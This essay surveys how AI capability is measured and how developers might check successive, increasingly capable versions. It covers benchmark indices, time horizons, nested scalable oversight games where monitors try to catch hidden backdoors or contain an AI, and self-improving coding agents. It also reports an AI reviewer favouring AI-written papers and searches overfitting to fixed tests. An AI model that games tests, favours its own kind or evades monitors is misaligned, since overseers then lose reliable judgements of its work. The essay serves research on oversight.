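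$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models have often taken different ones. A model that has taken both an old benchmark and a new one can connect them. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on benchmark X, and a later one scores 88 per cent on X but only 12 per cent on the harder benchmark Y. With slopes of 1, the later model's ability is two units above the difficulty of X and two units below that of Y, so Y is four units harder than X. A third model that scores 50 per cent on Y must then be four units better than the first, though the two have no test in common. The calculation has the same form as the chess ladder. Epoch fits hundreds of such links at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the method to make simple forecasts and reports that it can also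 detect sudden accelerations in capability.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index, that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks, and that a model that is brilliant in one specialty may get a low score.

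Epoch's staff can measure models that outdo them on every benchmark in the set, because they infer difficulty from which models fail rather than judging it themselves. But someone has to write each benchmark with a correct answer key, and the set has to include at least one benchmark that the best model hasn't nearly completed.

### How long would it take a person?

METR measures an AI model by its *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes with 50 per cent success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a version of this method that had four steps.

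1. Write software tasks, 228 in all, each with a program that marks the result.
2. Pay engineers to do them, typically about four attempts per task, and average the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks METR had no usable timings and took an expert's estimate.
3. Have each AI model try each task several times, on its own.
4. Fit a curve for each model and find where it crosses 50 per cent.

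The curve for model $j$ on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha_j$ stands for ability, and $\beta_j$ for how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If $\alpha_j$ is 4.8 and $\beta_j$ is 0.6, the chance reaches 50 per cent at $\log_2 t = 8$, which is 256 minutes. It reaches 80 per cent at about 52 minutes. A model with a "four-hour horizon" is therefore reliable only on much shorter work. How long the AI itself takes doesn't matter.

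METR also reports 80 per cent horizons, but these aren't separate measurements, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) points out that a model can therefore get better at very long tasks and end up with a *lower* 80 per cent horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

METR's staff don't need to be able to do a task themselves if they can hire and time someone who can. So this scale, too, can extend beyond its makers' abilities, but not beyond everyone's, because a task that no person has ever finished has no human completion time. Timing people becomes very expensive well before that limit. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

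### Running out of hard tasks

Those 31 tasks soon stopped giving precise measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, against about 5 for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

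The cause was the task suite's ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. With few failures, small choices in the analysis begin to matter. Later in March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older ones.

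The chart's last new point came in May, for Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a time horizon of *at least* 16 hours, again with a wide interval, on a suite whose longest tasks took a person about 30 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of these estimates, covers only public models and skips some releases, so the steps between points are uneven as well as imprecise.

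On 20 November METR published a new version, by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubled every four months.

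Models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR had models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of people. It also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. That is a bad sign for any plan in which each version tests the next. These models can do a week of well-defined programming, but for now people still have to supply the harder questions.

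### Do the units mean anything?

Whether Opus 4.6 was a big leap or a small increment depends on the scale. Its horizon was 12 hours, up from 5 for Opus 4.5, and that gain of 7 hours is more than all earlier models had gained put together. In doublings, the gain is about one and a quarter, compared with about six between GPT-4's 4 minutes and Opus 4.5's 5 hours. When Epoch launched its index, the ECI, it estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points, so the same step would be about 6 points, less than a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

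Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the question has no answer. Measuring the size of a step requires an *interval scale*, on which each extra unit means the same increase, as each extra degree Celsius does. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale. In his view, the familiar charts of ECI rising steadily and horizons rising steeply are nearly the same picture with different vertical axes.

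The argument applies to item response theory in particular. The theory assumes an S-shaped curve, which determines how many units lie between a score of 50 per cent and one of 88, but other curves fit the benchmark data about as well. As Lewis says, this does little harm by itself, since it mostly changes the fine detail. The greater difficulty is that people write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of ability, scores could keep rising at the old rate. We can distinguish this from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, merely shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

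Elo seems to be an exception because it has a good unit, but that unit measures winning. Under the formula, a player whose odds of winning double against one opponent has doubled them against all opponents. The best chess engines never lose to a human, yet Lewis doubts that anyone would call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never blundering.

Lewis concedes that some abilities have real units. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The case against a scale is therefore strongest for "general capability" and weakest for a narrow skill where people care about the measured quantity itself. Time horizons test this argument because they are measured in hours, which are real units, but they form an even scale only if equal multiples of human time are equal steps for an AI.

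Nguyen and Fithian found that equal ratios of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ can bend but never falls, and fitted it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. The result is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made a much easier jump than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures they tried.

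When they plotted ability directly, without converting it to human time, the points landed almost exactly on METR's published figures. So the original chart may have shown ability fairly well, with slightly wrong labels in minutes. But they warn that $f$ is not guaranteed to follow the same straight line for longer tasks, where it could go flat again or turn steep, and the November tasks are longer.

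They also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If the attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. A tester therefore learns much less from running one task ten times than from running ten different tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR's analysis had treated those times as exact and ignored failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between engineers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies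 every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend in time horizons. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary engineer would need, and the true horizons are rising faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

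We also can't tell from a stable trend over past models how it will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to the data. They fit equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

### The gap between the charts and the office

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scales with what OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80 per cent success, Naam's projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

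For the projections, Naam converts a model's ECI into a time horizon rather than using METR's own measurements, and uses the 80 per cent horizon, which METR itself considers less reliable. The analysis with the four curves claims that METR's 80 per cent horizons are off by about a factor of ten. If they are too long by that much, a good part of the factor of 33 is a statistical artefact. An error in the conversion from ECI is a less likely cause, because a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 25 ECI points, which is more than the whole gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

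Much of what remains probably comes from differences in the work. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, while real research is messy. METR's November results on judgement also suggest this. An hour of checkable work and an hour of office work are different units, so a tester who has measured steps in one can't infer their size in the other.

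### Relying on order alone

Even if Lewis is right that testers can trust only the order of the scores, they can still learn quite a lot from it. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Even benchmarks from different subjects had a median of 0.68. The order is fairly consistent, but it isn't fixed. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on the ECI, but not when people marked real work by hand. Testers can trust a ranking more when it covers a specific ability than when it covers ability in general.

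Tasks can also be ranked by difficulty, so a tester can place an agent among them. She can report that the new version usually solves the problems the old one failed but still fails the next harder group. That result doesn't depend on an index's units or zero point, so it will mean the same thing in five years even if those have changed.

It is also enough to state what stepwise checking needs. The original condition, $a_{k+1} - a_k \le r(a_k)$, subtracts one ability from another and so requires an interval scale. But write $h_k$ for the difficulty of the hardest problems that version $k$ can set and mark. The condition then becomes

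$$a_{k+1} \le h_k$$

which is only a comparison. In practice, the new version has to fail some problems that its tester can mark. If it solves them all, the step was too big for this test, whatever its size in points or hours.

Claims about speed need more than an ordering of the scores. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes an Anthropic policy threshold that applies when capabilities advance at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Measuring "twice as fast" requires equal units. With order alone, one could say that models now pass in six months a set of milestones *like* those that used to take a year, but deciding which milestones are alike again requires units. Counting places gained in a ranking doesn't solve the problem either because, as Lewis points out, a company that releases one large improvement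 as a hundred small ones would seem to have set off a burst of progress.

The tester can't ask for a step half the size of the last one, since "half" has no fixed meaning. But she can ask the developer to stop and let her test again as soon as the new version solves the next few problems on her list.

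## Choosing the size of the step

A tester who can ask a developer to pause has to decide how often to ask. If she waits too long, the new version may solve every problem she can mark, but if she tests too soon, she may not be able to distinguish it from the old one.

### Small steps are expensive to detect

Suppose the old version passes half of a large pool of items. The tester gives each version its own random sample of $n$ items. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference when there is none (5 per cent *significance*), and she wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one (80 per cent *power*). If the true pass rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs about

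$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

items, where 7.85 comes from the two error rates she chose.

| Old version | New version | Items per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

Halving the step roughly quadruples the items each test needs, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. It also doubles the number of tests. In total, checking a climb from 50 to 70 per cent takes about 90 items per version in one step, 740 in two steps and 5,900 in four.

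She needs far fewer items if she gives both versions the same ones, because then neither gets an easier sample by luck. Suppose the new version solves 15 per cent of all the items where the old one failed, and fails 5 per cent of all the items where the old one succeeded. That is a ten-point gain, and she can detect it with about 155 shared items instead of 385 separate ones for each version.

Small steps also require more verdicts, and each can be wrong. If she has a 95 per cent chance of judging each of twenty steps correctly, and the errors are independent, her chance of getting all twenty right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, she would need a 99.74 per cent chance of judging each step correctly.

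With separate samples, telling a ten-point gain from no gain takes about 530 items per version at 95 per cent accuracy and about 1,540 at 99.74 per cent. Roughly tripling the items therefore raises the chance of getting all twenty verdicts right from 36 to 95 per cent. Quadrupling them would only let the tester halve the step at 95 per cent accuracy, and she would then have forty verdicts to get right. As long as she can still mark the new version's answers, she should usually use extra items to make each verdict surer rather than to make the steps smaller.

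Adding more items reduces only the errors that come from luck. If the items measure the wrong ability, adding more will make the tester's result more precise but won't correct it.

### Old items, old versions and fresh items

A tester who writes new items for each version of an agent can't tell whether a falling score means a weaker agent or a harder test. She should reuse some items, called *anchors*, from one test to the next. If the new version of the agent does better on the anchors but worse overall, the new items are probably harder. The anchors have to stay secret, and she must replace them gradually as they become too easy.

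She should also compare each version with versions further back. If ability rises by five points per version, she needs 1,560 items to tell version 1 from version 2, but only 90 to tell version 1 from version 5. She can also detect slow decline this way. If ability falls by one point per version, she would need about 39,000 items to detect the loss between neighbouring versions, but after twenty versions the loss has grown to twenty points.

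Choosing the best of many candidates creates another error, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose a developer makes twenty new versions, all exactly as good as the old one, and tests each on 50 items, with an even chance of passing each item. The best version will score about 63 per cent on average. If the developer keeps that version and records its score, they will report a false gain of about 13 points. They can avoid this by retesting the version on items that weren't used to choose it, where it will score about 50 per cent.

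### How many overseers should stand in between?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to calculate the best step size. It studies *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. This is a form of stepwise checking, but the overseer has to catch an opponent that is trying to beat it, not just measure its ability.

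They had language models of varying strength play four games in both roles:

- in Mafia, villagers try to identify the one player with a secret role;
- in Debate, a judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters;
- in Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program;
- in Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a simulated company.

They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then fitted both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In the fitted curve, skill is flat while a model is too weak to play the game properly, rises in a straight line once it can, and is flat again when more ability no longer helps. They tested this shape on a counting game with a known perfect strategy, and the models' results roughly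 followed it.

To see what the curves imply for step size, take the simple case where an extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Let $\Delta$ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let $h$ be the overseer's head start, meaning its rating advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. With $n$ equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

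$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 600 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 58% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 44% |

Without a head start, an overseer can't expect to win more than half the time even against an equal, so every extra step is another chance to lose. With a large head start, a few steps help a great deal, but beyond about six, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of a narrower gap at each step. Engels and colleagues proved that as the head start grows without limit, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability, or about one unit on the item response scale.

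In their own games, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points if the developer chose the best number of steps.

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the final system gets stronger. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped overseers more than opponents, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it helped opponents more. Two steps were best for a middle range of gaps there, but for wider gaps a single step was best, though it was unlikely to succeed.

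These percentages are rough. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and calculated the chains by assuming the steps are independent and the curves continue in a straight line. They also told the models to act as opponents, which may be a poor guide to how an uncooperative system would behave. The qualitative result is more useful to a tester, who should find out whether an overseer reliably beats an equally capable opponent before adding more levels.

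Later work hasn't yet put this into practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study and develops a protocol with formal guarantees for overseeing an agent while it works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

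Stepwise checking is easier to study in programs that edit their own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Its steps could be any size because a proof has no sampling error, but useful proofs about real AI systems are almost impossible to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

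Their program, the DGM, is a coding agent made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. It can rewrite that software but not the model.

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A language model reads the parent's failed attempts and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, producing a child.
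4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, which hidden tests mark automatically.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main experiment used tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. To save money, Zhang and colleagues gave each child ten tasks at first, 50 more if it could still edit code, and another 140 if it looked like one of the best. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20. One run took about two weeks and $22,000.

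The DGM's tester is far weaker than the agents. It runs fixed tests and could not repair a bug itself. The tester is also external, so the DGM does not meet Mahoney's definition of self-improvement. Still, the DGM shows that a simple tester can guide a more capable program through many useful changes.

The DGM did not follow stepwise checking strictly, since two ancestors of its best agent scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues always built on the highest scorer instead, the best agent reached only 39.7 per cent. When they kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, it reached 23 per cent.

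A second experiment shows why winners should be tested on fresh items. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the DGM's score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent and the winner 30.7. The improvement was real, but about a third smaller than it had appeared on the 50 tasks.

The DGM also assumes that an agent which scores well on ordinary tasks will be good at building successors, an assumption that appeared earlier in the regress objection to testing self-improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this by comparing each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants later achieved. Under the DGM's method, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's own score was a weak predictor of how well its descendants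 would do.

Their program, the HGM, therefore scores a whole lineage. It divides the total number of tasks that an agent and all its descendants passed by the total they attempted. After Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the comparison circular, this estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success. Those correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the estimate's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, 0.51 against 0.41.

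In a matched comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM's best agent solved 56.7 per cent and the DGM's solved 53.3, a difference of two tasks, which is far too small to establish which agent is better. The saving in computing is clearer, since the HGM used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231. In a larger run on 500 tasks, the HGM's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the same agent solved 40.1 per cent and its ancestor solved 34.8, a difference of eleven tasks.

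Scoring lineages is another form of the comparison across generations, but the tester can't use it to judge a version's ability to build successors until that version has built some. This is acceptable for small programs in a sandbox. However, it would defeat the purpose of a safety rule that nobody makes the next version until the present one has passed.

### When the test becomes the ceiling

A program that keeps whatever scores higher can improve only in ways its test detects. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement of a new method, researcher Alex Iacob calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". When Iacob and colleagues ran long searches with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled because the candidates all looked about equally good.

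A fixed test can mislead a search well before it reaches that ceiling. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the DGM and HGM in November with a newer, cheaper language model that cut the cost of a DGM run to about $45. Both programs repeatedly used the same 60 tasks to guide their changes. On those tasks, the starting agent scored 60 per cent, the DGM's final agent 86.7 and the HGM's 88.3. On two other benchmarks, where the starting agent scored 64, the final agents scored between 62.7 and 65.3. Nearly all of the improvement was specific to the 60 tasks. With a second language model, some of the gains did carry over.

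The Cambridge method lets the evaluator improve too. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that evolves agents that do the work alongside agents that judge it.

1. Freeze one judge and use it to score every worker for a period.
2. Meanwhile, breed rival judges and score them on anchors, in this case a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as human grades for mathematical proofs.
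3. At the end of the period, replace the judge only if a rival does better on the anchors by a cautious estimate. A tie keeps the old judge.
4. Erase every score that depended on the old judge, and score the surviving agents again as needed.
5. Make each period about twice as long as the last.

The freezing gives workers a fixed target, and the anchors stop the judges from drifting. Let $Q$ be a judge's true score on the anchors, and suppose each estimate of it is within $\eta$. Then

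$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

The old judge's score may be too low by up to $\eta$ and the new one's too high by up to $\eta$, so a replacement can be worse than the old judge by at most $2\eta$. Over ten replacements, the loss could reach $20\eta$, which is another reason to limit the number of steps. Making each period twice as long as the last keeps that number small, since a search of 1,000 evaluations then has only about ten points at which the judge can change. If every comparison uses the full set of anchors, $\eta$ is zero and the judge's score on them can't fall.

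On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the new method produced an agent that passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. Programming has reliable tests, and the evolving judge only added a second opinion on the code. The results are harder to interpret where the judge was the only guide. The search produced AI writers of scientific papers whose work a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the time, up from 21.8 per cent at a similar search cost. But one reviewer accepted 2 per cent of the new writer's papers and another accepted 81 per cent, and the new method had produced one of the four reviewers. For mathematical proofs, the best agent had a slightly higher average mark than a hand-designed system, but earned full marks less often. Without the new method's grader on the panel, the two averages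 were almost equal.

The method also reduced a form of self-preference. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The Cambridge team collected the AI-written papers that each replaced judge had accepted, then rewarded later judges for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate overall.

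This is the closest working example of testers that improve along with what they test. It still depends on people, because every new judge must score well on answers that people or reliable tests supplied. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these fixed anchors also limit what the judges can measure. If workers become better than anyone who could label an anchor, a judge may still score well on the old anchors but misjudge the new work.

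### Harmful changes and noisy tests

Mahoney proposed a duel to the death between a program and its altered copy, but doubted the idea himself. He expected the copy to be worse than the original on average, and the results of the duel to be too noisy to offset that loss.

A small calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose children are on average 5 points less able than their parent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about three in ten are better. With a perfect test, which keeps a child only if it is better than its parent, the survivor of each contest is on average about 2 points better than the parent. If the test result has a correlation of only 0.3 with the true difference, the survivor is on average about 1 point worse, and the line declines. For these figures, the correlation has to be slightly above 0.5 for the line to improve.

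Smaller steps make the problem worse. If each change is half as large but the test is as noisy as before, the correlation falls by nearly half. A developer who responds to failed contests by making smaller changes may therefore slow the decline without reversing it.

Having more children helps. If the parent makes twenty and keeps the best scorer, even with a correlation of 0.3 the winner is on average about 0.6 points better than the parent. The DGM and HGM similarly benefit from making many agents, and they also keep old ones, so one bad choice doesn't end the lineage.

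Mahoney's premise that changes are harmful on average is doubtful for current programs, which choose their edits with some understanding of code. Ren and colleagues tested this with a program called ELITE, which improves itself without attempting benchmark tasks. In each round it proposes seven changes, builds each one separately, reads the resulting code, and combines the parts that seem to work well together. Automatic checks confirm only that the result runs and has the necessary functions.

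Afterwards, the researchers measured the first successful round of one run on 60 programming tasks. The parent solved 60 per cent, six of its seven children solved between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, and the seventh solved 3.3 per cent. Even with the seventh included, the children's average score was higher than the parent's. The combined version solved 81.7 per cent, and after ten rounds the score was 86.7 per cent, despite two drops that ELITE could not have detected. Averaged over three runs, ELITE's final agents scored 73.3 and 69.3 per cent on the two benchmarks where the DGM and HGM had hardly improved.

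Without the simple checks, the average over all three benchmarks fell to 52 per cent, below the starting agent's 62.7 per cent. Such checks were also needed in the original DGM experiment, where only 51.3 per cent of the children could still edit code. A weak tester can be very useful when most changes help and the harmful ones fail in obvious ways, but checking that the program runs would not catch subtly harmful changes.

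ELITE comes close to the simulation Mahoney asked for, since nothing outside it measures whether a child is more capable. But its language model never changes and had a great deal of programming knowledge from the start. Most of the gain in the measured run came in the first successful round, so the program may mainly have been finding better ways to use ability it already had.

### When the step cannot be made smaller

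Sometimes the developer can't make the step smaller. A new training method may produce a much stronger model in a single step, or a rival's model may arrive with no intermediate versions.

The tester can still look for intermediate levels within the new version. She can test any copies the developer saved during training, in order, and she can limit the time or computing power the model may use. In the Cambridge experiments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 68.8 per cent of held-out DeepSWE tasks at low reasoning effort, 76.8 at medium and 83.0 at high, so a single model gave three levels to compare. But a restricted model isn't the same as a less capable one, and it may not show abilities that appear only at full effort.

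Another option is to strengthen the tester instead of slowing the agent. In the formula for nested oversight with only one step, 100 extra points of head start offset 100 extra points of gap. More time, better tools, access to the agent's working or help from several earlier versions could add to the head start. The tester should measure how much they help on problems with known answers, because a tool may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

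She can also write harder problems before the new version arrives. If her hardest planted problems are only slightly beyond the old version, the new one will solve them all after a large step. She has a better chance of finding where it starts to fail if she plants problems at many levels of difficulty, including some far harder than any she expects it to solve.

If the new version still solves every problem on the test, the developer can let people use it for work whose results they can check, but she shouldn't let it approve its own successor. She should keep the last version she could measure and wait to build further on the new one until she has a test that it sometimes fails.

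## Telling a real jump in ability from a jump in the score

Suppose a task needs 50 correct actions in a row, and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each action right 90 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 200. At 95 per cent per action it will finish 8 per cent of its attempts, and at 99 per cent it will finish 61 per cent. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

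$$P = p^n$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting one action right and $n$ is the number of actions.

| Chance of getting one action right | Chance of finishing 50 actions | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 actions |
| 95% | 8% | 14 actions |
| 99% | 61% | 69 actions |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 actions |

A tester who counts only finished tasks will see almost no successes for a long time and then a steep climb, even though the agent was improving all along. She may even record a success rate of zero for an agent that can sometimes succeed. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

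Halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, as the last column of the table shows. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher says recent progress felt sudden because models made fewer mistakes per action until the tools became reliable enough to be useful. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had tipped "across an invisible capability line", and could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. His impression can be right even though Epoch AI's index shows only a small difference between GPT-5.2, which scored 152.0, and GPT-5.1, which was four weeks older and scored 150.3, with overlapping error ranges.

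### The claim of emergent abilities, and the reply

Researchers had this argument about language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted published scores from five families of models against the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

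On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. In another test, models have to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, a much bigger model of similar design, later did better than chance.

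Wei and colleagues saw that the marking might partly explain the sudden gains. If a model gets credit only for an exactly correct answer, gradual improvement can stay hidden. In six of the tasks, they found that models were already giving the right answers more probability as they grew, even at sizes where their scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice. They also warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Following written instructions seemed at first to need a model with 68 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but other researchers soon produced the ability in smaller models.

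Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most emergent abilities were a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. They supported this in three ways.

1. They re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, and the sudden rise became a smooth one. With many more questions, the small models' accuracy also turned out to be above zero.
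2. They went through BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.
3. They made "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

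*Brain in a Vat* (2023) argues that a score that behaves like $x^n$ appears to jump if researchers measure it at only a few points. Few developers can afford to train models of every size in between. The same principle applies to a three-digit sum as to the 50-action calculation, though the sum is a much shorter task.

### What later experiments add

The reply has held up well as a warning about metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still illustrates the debate with a case where accuracy jumps while the model's loss falls smoothly and predictably. The reply has held up less well as a general explanation.

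*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of by size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same ability. On some tests, they all scored no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point, and then improved. The paper also argues that a smooth metric can mislead as badly as a harsh one. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always answers "A" with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 per cent has a score of 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show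 a model learning to hedge. The paper concludes that emergent abilities still appear when the metric changes.

Chance can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Developers usually train one model of each size, so nobody knows how a second attempt would have turned out. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on the same addition problems, changing only the random starting point. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either could add the longer numbers or couldn't, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. But someone who trained one model per size would probably see a run of failures followed by a run of successes, and would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at a particular size.

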